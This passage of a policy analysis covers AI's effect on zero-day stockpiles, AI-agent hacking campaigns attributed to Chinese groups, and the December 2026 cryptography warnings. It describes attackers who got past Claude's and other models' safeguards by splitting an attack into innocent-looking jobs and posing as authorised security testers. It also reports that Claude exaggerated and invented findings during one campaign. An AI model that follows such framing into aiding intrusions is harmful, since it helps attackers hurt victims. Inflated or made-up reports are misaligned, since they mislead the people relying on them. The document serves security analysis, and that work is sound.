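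### How much of this was new

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about building exploits and finding flaws.

Its results on building exploits supported Anthropic's position. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview and because both models were close to the maximum score on the older tests.

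The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. At 21 large organisations that used Mythos Preview, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

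The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as capable as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves human checkers time.

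There was also disagreement about whether the model broke the trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in *The AI Security Landscape* that capabilities "remain on trend". In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than both estimates predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks were no longer useful for measuring it.

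The question matters less now that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched the newer Mythos 5. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and Kimi's result suggests they were about right. The sceptics' best argument is that cheap models can find most of the flaws that Mythos can. If they are right, that is also bad news for intelligence agencies, because a rival never had to wait for a model like Mythos to repair its own systems.

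### Stocks of zero-days

Intelligence agencies keep stocks of zero-days to enter a target's systems when they need to. Each is useful only until someone else finds it and the target repairs it. The best public data on how long that takes comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). It covers more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a group of exploit developers that the report calls BUSBY.

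The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the first discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the stock. Ablon and Bogart thought this overlap was low partly because private exploit developers and public researchers look for different flaws with different techniques. They found no characteristic that predicted which exploits would last, though their sample was too small to rule one out. Writing an exploit took a median of 22 days.

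The figures of 6.9 years and 5.7 percent don't quite fit together. If exploits expired at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13 percent of the stock each year. The 5.7 percent is a median over one-year periods, and some years were much worse than others. The rate also wasn't constant. The quartiles imply losses of about 17 percent a year during an exploit's first year and a half and 13 percent a year after that.

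Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out a more basic limit of RAND's study, which counts only flaws that became public. Its data cannot show how often an adversary found a flaw and told nobody, which is the more worrying case.

Suppose an agency holds 100 zero-days and loses a fixed share r of them each year. If it finds no new ones, it has 100 × (1 − r)^t left after t years. To keep the stock at 100, it must find 100 × r new ones each year.

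| Lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Time to lose half | New ones needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | 94 | 84 | 75 | 12 years | 6 |
| 13% (implied by a 6.9-year life) | 87 | 65 | 48 | 5 years | 13 |
| 40% | 60 | 22 | 8 | 16 months | 40 |
| 80% | 20 | 1 | 0 | 5 months | 80 |

The 40 percent row is a guess based on the recent rise in discoveries. In May the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's count recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in an average month of 2025. If that pace lasted, and flaws in a secret stock were as likely to be found as any others, the rate of loss would also rise 3.6 times. RAND's 5.7 percent a year would become about 19 percent, and the 13 percent would become about 41 percent. The true figure could be lower, because the surge may fade once AI has cleared the backlog of old flaws,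 and because agencies presumably prefer flaws that are hard to find. The 80 percent row would require a rival or a software maker to search almost everything thoroughly.

### Will AI find the same flaws?

All of this depends on whether different AI models tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 50 flaws that a good searcher could find. If an American team and a Chinese team each find 5 of them independently, the two lists will have an average of 0.5 flaws in common. If each side instead has a model that finds 40 of the 50, an average of 32 of the American flaws will also be on the Chinese list, leaving 8 that only the Americans know. More thorough searching alone raises the overlap from 10 percent to 80 percent. The overlap will be greater still if the two models search in similar ways.

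Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether rival models find the same flaws is thin and indirect. Anthropic gave each copy of Mythos Preview a different file partly because the copies would otherwise have been likely to report the same bug hundreds of times, but overlap between copies of one model is weaker evidence than overlap between rival models. The curl result is more useful because a much stronger model found almost nothing new in code that other AI tools had already checked. Either the tools find largely the same flaws or curl had hardly any left, and both possibilities are bad for an agency that holds a curl exploit.

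Ablon and Bogart inferred from the long average lifetime of zero-days that the ones governments use are probably old. Mythos Preview found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, including one in the video software FFmpeg that reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years. Based on RAND's figures, a flaw that had survived that long seemed to be among the safest for an agency to hold, but this no longer seems true.

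### How an agency loses its access

A rival can repair its systems without finding the flaws itself. When American companies use Mythos to fix their products, as they do under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Chinese users of those products get the same updates. Every repair protects American networks and may also close a way into Chinese ones. China can also use its own models to search the Chinese-made software that American companies have no reason to check, and to fix its private copies of open-source programs without telling anyone.

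The losses will be uneven. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the flaw, because it shows attackers where to look on any machine that still lacks it. Agencies may therefore find targets that are slow to install patches easier to enter than before. Ablon and Bogart also describe "immortal" flaws, in products whose makers no longer issue updates. China, like other countries, has old industrial equipment that will take years to replace.

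Many hacking operations, perhaps most, use known flaws that the target has not fixed. Agencies need zero-days for targets that keep their software up to date, as the targets that matter most to them, such as military commands and security ministries, are likely to do. If AI helps more Chinese offices keep their software up to date, American agencies will need zero-days against more targets while their stock is shrinking.

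Repairing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. An agency uses an exploit to get into a system and a separate program, called an implant, to stay there. American agencies would therefore first lose the ability to enter new systems. They would keep their existing access until the other side found the implants, and AI can help with that search too.

An agency with a strong model can also replace the zero-days it loses. The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), while CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants, had no access to it. By June, according to Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), the NSA was reportedly using it for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If 40 percent of zero-days are lost each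 year, keeping a stock of 100 takes 40 new ones a year. Finding that many would once have needed a large staff of rare experts, but now looks feasible. But the rival's model must miss the new flaws, so this works only while the American model is clearly better or can search far more code. The number of flaws in existing software also falls as both sides repair it, though programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

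Faster rediscovery also changes an old argument about whether a government should keep the software flaws it finds or report them to the makers. Keeping a flaw secret leaves the government's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. When rediscovery was rare, that risk was small and an exploit stayed useful for years. Ablon and Bogart thought some would reasonably conclude from this that stockpiling made sense. If 40 percent of exploits stop working each year, an exploit has only about a one in five chance of still working after three years, and a rival may be using the same flaw against American networks in the meantime. An agency saving an exploit for a crisis would then do better to use it soon or report the flaw.

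## Chinese state hacking before and after AI agents

Chinese state hackers broke into important American networks, and stayed in some for years, before AI could help them much. Two of their campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, are a useful baseline for judging what AI agents have added. An agent here is a model that works towards a goal by itself, using software tools and reacting to the results.

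### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The American government first warned of Volt Typhoon in May 2023. *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (Statecraft & Strategy, 2026) describes the group's break-ins at utilities and transport networks in the United States and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. The group exploited routers, firewalls and the VPNs that staff use to connect remotely, according to Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024). It then relied heavily on stolen administrator passwords and on tools already on the victims' machines, a technique security specialists call "living off the land", so its activity looked much like ordinary maintenance.

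The hackers took control of some victims' surveillance cameras and gained access that could have let them disrupt energy and water controls. They had kept their access to some networks for at least five years, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, from ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber agency. Water companies have few secrets worth stealing, so American officials concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage in a war. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi from the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise argues that China keeps dormant access to infrastructure for leverage in peacetime and disruption in wartime.

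Salt Typhoon spied on telephone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Wiretap records could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has found. How long the group went unnoticed is less clear than for Volt Typhoon. CISA (2025) and its partners described long-term access to networks on several continents by hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's. That wider campaign goes back to at least 2021, so parts of it may have run for three years before the US government announced the telephone breaches in October 2024.

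Chinese hackers had also automated some of the dull work without AI. *Dark models*, an opinion article (Lee, 2026), describes a contractor group that operated from 2018 to June 2026. Its QScan system scanned targets from many machines, and its QTRouter system relayed the hackers' traffic. The targets included NASA and the US Senate, and the company behind the group had the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military as clients. The Justice Department seized the domains behind both systems in August 2026. A large Chinese operation could already look for weaknesses in many places at once, but breaking in, moving through a network and sorting the stolen data were harder to automate.

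### The campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models for these later stages. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

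The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the system divided the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate, such as scanning a server or testing a password. It gave these jobs to separate copies of Claude. The hackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude spent one to four hours mapping the target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and confirming that it would work. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack, after which Claude broke in and explored the network. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

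Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, so the figure measures activity rather than skill. People chose the targets and made the important decisions. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, and the estimate may leave out the time people spent building the system.

At face value, the estimate means the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. If the estimate leaves out this checking, and the checking took another tenth of the original effort, the same staff could run only three to five times as many operations.

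Outside researchers had doubts about the report. Anthropic had not named any victims or published the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would let other security teams check the account or look for the same intruders. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained that the company had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, another security firm, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. China denied involvement, and Anthropic published too little for outsiders to judge the attribution.

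The claim about Claude's role is easier to believe now that several other companies have described similar attacks. GTG-1002 mostly used free, standard hacking tools and put its own effort into connecting them to a model. Within a year, other hackers could download software that did this.

### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

ARTEX is an open-source program that coordinates a team of AI agents to test a network's defences, and it works with any AI model. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, developed it. Li said it was meant for research and authorised testing, and withdrew it on 8 October after hackers abused it, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible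 on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

Two American security teams have reported the clearest cases of state use. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) concerns Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used stolen credentials from ConnectWise to get into the systems of the company's customers, which use its software to manage their computers. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. Most of the targeting failed, but in several cases the group went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours.

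The other team, at the security company CrowdStrike, followed a China-based group called Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the eleven days from 17 October. Many were foreign ministries, but the targets also included American semiconductor, defence and nuclear companies.

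Accounts of Vapor Panda's success differ widely. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets. Cornelißen reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine. The larger figure may include lesser kinds of access. Nine is the safer count of organisations where the group is known to have acted once inside.

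ARTEX is a Chinese tool, but its use in an attack does not show that the Chinese state was responsible, particularly because anyone can download it. Criminals have also used it, according to an FBI alert in November, and nobody has publicly tied some of the best-known attacks to any group. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that an unidentified attacker using ARTEX stole data from South Korean financial institutions. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, denied any knowledge of the ARTEX attacks.

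An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 is also unattributed, although China is the obvious suspect. According to findings by the Israeli security firm Dream, recounted by Lee, up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised test, much as GTG-1002 had done. Dream could not tell which model they used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without saying who was behind it.

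| AI-agent campaign | Who was responsible | Reported reach | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Not established | 21 systems mapped | At least 85 accounts, over 2,500 records |
| Storm-0940, from September 2026 | State-aligned Chinese group, according to Microsoft | Over 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts | "Many" organisations, most attempts failed |
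| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | China-based espionage group, according to CrowdStrike | Over 200 organisations | Nine confirmed |
| South Korean finance, reported October 2026 | Unknown | Several institutions | Stolen data |

### The British and American warnings

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the rise to freely available attack programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

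Three weeks earlier its head, Richard Horne, had warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was coming. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not at that point seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software makers were finding and fixing far more. The two statements are compatible if attackers mostly used their agents to try stolen passwords and take advantage of old mistakes. The November post gives no count of attacks, and some of the rise may come from hackers who would have attacked anyway and changed tools.

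The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that hackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The bureau did not say who was responsible and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but according to The Hacker News it did not separate attempts from break-ins.

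These warnings are good evidence that attackers have widely adopted agents, but weak evidence about China, because both agencies grouped all kinds of attackers together. They also don't show another campaign like Volt Typhoon. The campaigns that companies have described in detail were for espionage or data theft, and an attack on an infrastructure company may reach only its office computers.

### Identifying the attacker

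Investigators usually identify a hacking group by comparing the servers, malware and habits in a new attack with those in older ones. ConnectWise published internet addresses from its breach, and Microsoft matched them with addresses in its own investigations of Storm-0940, which connects the breach to the group. Connecting the group to a government takes other evidence, such as years of consistent targets or intelligence that officials will not publish.

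Agents make some of these clues less useful. If a spy agency and a criminal gang both download ARTEX, investigators can no longer tell them apart by the tool. Investigators have sometimes guessed a group's time zone from its working hours, but agents also work at night and on holidays. ARTEX can leave its name in the traffic it sends, but Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that attackers may replace that name with a label such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

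The choice of model may matter more. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 at work because the group used its service. Lee argues that Chinese companies do not report such misuse of their models. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own chips leaves no record with any company, so investigators have only the traces in the victims' networks.

But those traces have been plentiful. CrowdStrike published its report on Vapor Panda on 29 October, twelve days after the campaign began, whereas Volt Typhoon had stayed in some networks for at least five years. An operation that touches 200 organisations can be discovered at any one of them. So far, agents seem to have made attacks easier to notice, even if some are harder to attribute to a particular government.

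### What agents add for a skilled service

AI mostly gives a state with good hackers more capacity. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm cited by Lee, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. Taiwan's government recorded about 2.4 million attempts a day in 2024, but doubling the number of attempts would not necessarily double the number of break-ins.

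Cornelißen reports that CrowdStrike thought Vapor Panda was using ARTEX to gain more access in less time, rather than for a new mission. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly says that AI is unlikely to change the goals of attackers in general but highly likely to increase their speed and scale. More access still helps an intelligence service. It can try ministries that it once lacked the staff to attack, and breaching a single supplier such as ConnectWise can give it access to many customers.

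Speed matters because defenders need time to react. If a security team takes eight hours to investigate an alert and the intruder needs three to gain privileged access, the intruder has five hours to copy files or create accounts that will still work after the repair.

Agents can also analyze the data they steal, as Claude did in the 2025 campaign when it sorted stolen data by intelligence value. This could help most after a theft like Salt Typhoon's, where the call records of millions of people are of little use until someone finds the few that matter. Language models also help with work other than break-ins. Google has described them as essential tools for government-backed hackers' research and targeting.

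The public record of autumn 2026 probably understates what frontier AI could add to Chinese state hacking. The attacks mostly used familiar weaknesses, and the model named was DeepSeek. Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only in November. No reported campaign shows a Chinese group using AI to find a supply of new zero-days, but a group that did so quietly might not appear in public reports for years.

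### What still holds attackers back

In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents, according to The Hacker News. Better models may need less checking than Claude did in 2025, but a spy agency has other reasons to keep control. An agent that strays into a water plant's network could break something the agency wanted to leave alone, and the victim might mistake the accident for an act of war.

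Noise is a more immediate problem for the attackers. In the ConnectWise incident, Microsoft recorded up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone. Greig reports that nearly 98 percent of the activity ended in a locked account. That much noise might be acceptable for a quick theft, but it would ruin an operation like Volt Typhoon, which depends on staying hidden until a war. The NCSC warned that future programs may be quieter.

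A skilled service can also divide the work, using noisy agents to get into many networks and careful people to stay in the few that matter. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Defenders who stop the agents may still have to look for the people who came in after them.

Fear of retaliation has done little to stop China from spying or gaining footholds in networks. Ferren and colleagues conclude that American deterrence has not changed China's behaviour, and that American cyber operations have disrupted individual campaigns without much reducing China's overall capacity. Fear of retaliation may do more to prevent sabotage. China has not visibly used Volt Typhoon's access to cut off power or water, although it may be saving that access for a war. Harder attribution could weaken this restraint in peacetime, when a government wants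 good evidence before it retaliates. It would matter much less if Guam lost power during an invasion of Taiwan, because the invasion would already make China the obvious suspect.

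## The cryptography warnings of December 2026: codes, stored secrets and the change to new encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A software maker can repair a bug in an encryption program, but if the mathematics behind the encryption is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to a different kind. A rival that found the same weaknesses might be able to read messages it cannot read now, including old ones it has already intercepted and stored.

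### The mathematical problems behind encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening to everything they send. Each computer has a private number and publishes another number calculated from it. The calculation is easy, but reversing it would take far too long. The computers then use the key to encrypt their messages with a faster, conventional cipher. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank logins, private calls, cars and a city's electrical grid among the things cryptography protects.

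RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner picks two prime numbers, keeps them private and publishes their product. With the primes 3 and 11, the public number is 33. To send the message "4", the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. To work out that the right power is seven, a person needs to know that 33 is 3 × 11. Anyone can factor 33, but real RSA numbers have more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them.

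Elliptic-curve cryptography offers similar security with much shorter keys. The public number is the position of a point on a curve after a secret number of jumps, and an eavesdropper has to work out the number of jumps. On a 256-bit curve, where the secret number is 256 binary digits long, the best published method takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about ten trillion years.

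A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand such a machine. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

The lattice problem is easier to picture as a set of equations with deliberate errors. The equations 2x + 3y = 13 and x + 4y = 14 have the solution x = 2 and y = 3. If the owner of this secret solution changes each total by one and publishes 14 and 13, the usual method gives x = 3.4 and y = 2.4, which round to the wrong answer. An attacker could still find two unknowns by trying all the possibilities, but ML-KEM uses hundreds, and no published method, classical or quantum, can remove the errors in a practical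 time. To keep the keys short, ML-KEM and ML-DSA also generate many of their equations from a few by a fixed pattern. Mathematicians call the resulting lattices structured, and have long worried that attackers could use the pattern as a shortcut.

### The week of the warnings

On 30 November Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards that many organisations had not yet adopted.

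Two days later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on discoveries, disclosed by American AI companies, that affected the security of some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's press release, which refers to "some cryptographic systems currently in use". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quoted a more alarming phrase from the NSA, "significant threat". British officials confirmed the discovery but also saw no immediate threat.

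Within hours, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had backed the government's advice, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*. The agencies named no algorithms, and many people took the warning to be about Anthropic's lattice research, though Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote at the time that the link was unclear. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the undisclosed flaws had nothing to do with the lattice papers.

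### What is public about the flaws

The *New York Times* reported on 7 December that the models had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. If OpenAI's model had no hint of where to look, the replication is much better evidence than the software cases are that rival models find the same weaknesses, and it took only a month or so. If the model did have a hint, Chinese laboratories now have one too, because they know that a weakness exists and roughly where to look.

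The severity of the weakness is still unknown. Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, notes that one of the newspaper's sources thought only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography was exposed. No AI company or government agency has named the affected curves. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network, has called the curve BN254 insecure.

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to check for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are larger than the usual 256-bit curves, and accepted RSA as a stopgap. From this, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's encryption code, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda added that the attack presumably runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no progress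 in building quantum ones. But the NSA had not approved 256-bit curves for national security systems, so it might have told operators to check for them even if they were still secure. The later newspaper report supports Valsorda's reading without confirming it.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several other hints from people who may or may not have known the details. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

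Cryptographers call a code broken once someone finds an attack clearly faster than the code was supposed to allow, even if the attack is too expensive for anyone to run. As an invented example, suppose an attack reduced the work on a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^80. The machine that needed ten trillion years would now need two weeks. If the exponent for a 384-bit curve fell in the same proportion, from 2^192 steps to 2^120, the machine would still need about 40 billion years. A flaw of this kind would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384. It would also fit Valsorda's suggestion that the threat is not "widespread", because few organisations could pay for the attack.

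| Encryption | What an attacker must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factor a very large number | NSA accepts it as a stopgap |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Count the jumps on a curve | Suspected of a serious weakness, not approved for national security systems |
| 384-bit elliptic curve (P-384) | Count the jumps on a larger curve | NSA accepts it as a stopgap |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Remove the errors from lattice equations | Recommended replacement, with one new theoretical attack |

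If Valsorda is right, a rival with the attack would gain most from ordinary commercial and personal communications, because browsers, messaging apps and companies' private connections have relied heavily on 256-bit curves. American classified networks should be safer because their approved methods are stronger, but the NSA has told operators to search for unapproved ones, which suggests it is not sure there are none. Much useful intelligence, such as contractors' emails and officials' private messages, also never passes through a classified network.

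### Doubts about the replacement

The government's advice is awkward because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on the structured lattices that Anthropic's models attacked. Anthropic said its results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices."

Cryptographers mostly replied that the attack was much too slow to matter. It needs a quantum computer, and TechSpot reports that it is considerably slower than existing methods at current key sizes and beats them only at much larger ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, found that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Soghoian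 pointed out that NIST's reply seemed to cover only the published research. The companies later said that the private findings did not affect the post-quantum standards either.

Valsorda thought the lattice result should even be reassuring, because it showed that the AI companies were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and had found no better attack. That is reasonable, but the result is evidence only about the models of November 2026. A year earlier, 256-bit elliptic curves had survived decades of human study, and a similar argument would have led people to judge them safe.

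Switching is still better than waiting. AI has apparently found a weakness in elliptic curves, and a quantum computer would break them completely, while the known attack on lattices is impractical. Organisations can also use a hybrid, which combines an old method and a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to discourage hybrids, but it now allows one that combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve. If the curve has already failed, this hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM alone.

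Another precaution is the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, which the NSA calls "cryptographic agility". NIST has a signature standard that does not use lattices, and in 2025 it chose a backup method for agreeing on keys, based on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. A government that needs nine years to change algorithms has to predict which mathematics will withstand nine more years of AI progress, but one that can change in months can recover from a bad choice.

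### Collecting now, decrypting later

A rival can record encrypted messages now, along with the public numbers the computers exchanged, and read them later. If it learns to reverse the calculation that produced those numbers, it can recover the key and decrypt the recording. The NSA says adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose. Changing the encryption protects future messages but not the copies a rival already has.

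Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. There is trouble if

x + y > z.

The United States normally declassifies old records after 25 years, so x = 25. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change. From December 2026 to the end of 2035 is nine years, so y = 9 and x + y = 34. A message sent in December 2035, just before the change, would need 25 more years of protection, so the old encryption must hold until about 2060.

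The order sets earlier deadlines for the most valuable and sensitive systems, which must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. It makes sense to change key agreement first, because a rival can use a recorded key exchange years later, while a forged signature is useful only as long as some computer still accepts the old kind. This reasoning doesn't apply to equipment that can never accept a new kind of signature, and Sabin notes that some protections are built into machines for their whole working life.

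The table treats each change as complete at the end of the year named, except for the mid-2027 target. The last column is based on a hypothetical case in which a rival breaks the old encryption at the end of 2028.

| Old encryption ends | Years to change (y) | Secrecy plus change (x + y) | Old encryption must hold until | Years of new messages a rival could read as they are sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
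| Mid-2027 (Anthropic and OpenAI's target) | 0.5 | 25.5 | Mid-2052 | 0 |
| 2029 (Google's recommendation) | 3 | 28 | 2054 | 1 |
| 2030 (federal deadline for key exchange in the most sensitive systems) | 4 | 29 | 2055 | 2 |
| 2035 (final federal deadline) | 9 | 34 | 2060 | 7 |

Even the fastest change to new encryption leaves 25-year secrets at risk until the 2050s, because most of that time is the 25 years the secrets must be kept, which no engineering effort can shorten. But a fast change greatly reduces how much a rival can read. For example, an agency that finishes in 2030 rather than 2035 protects five more years of messages.

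Mosca's inequality compares lead time with deployment time plus x, the number of years the secrets must be kept. The added years make codes harder to protect than most networks. A network is safe if its owner repairs it the day before the rival is ready to attack, but a code has to be replaced x years before then. The value of x varies widely, since an order to move a ship may be worthless to a rival after a week, while an agent's name may need protection for life. Agencies should therefore start with the systems that carry their longest-lived secrets.

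Until recently, z was mostly a guess about when someone would build a large quantum computer. For elliptic curves, it now also depends on when a rival can find the flaw that Anthropic's model had found by October, and on how much the attack costs. If Chinese models trail American ones in mathematics by the same four to seven months measured in hacking, one could find the flaw during 2027. Nobody has publicly measured the lag in mathematics, and a Chinese mathematician could have found the flaw already.

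The inequality also treats a code as safe one day and useless the next, but an expensive attack would do its damage more slowly. If recovering one key cost a million dollars, a rival could afford to decrypt only a few hundred recordings, and would first have to guess which were the most valuable. It could decrypt the rest as the cost fell.

### The price of a hurried change

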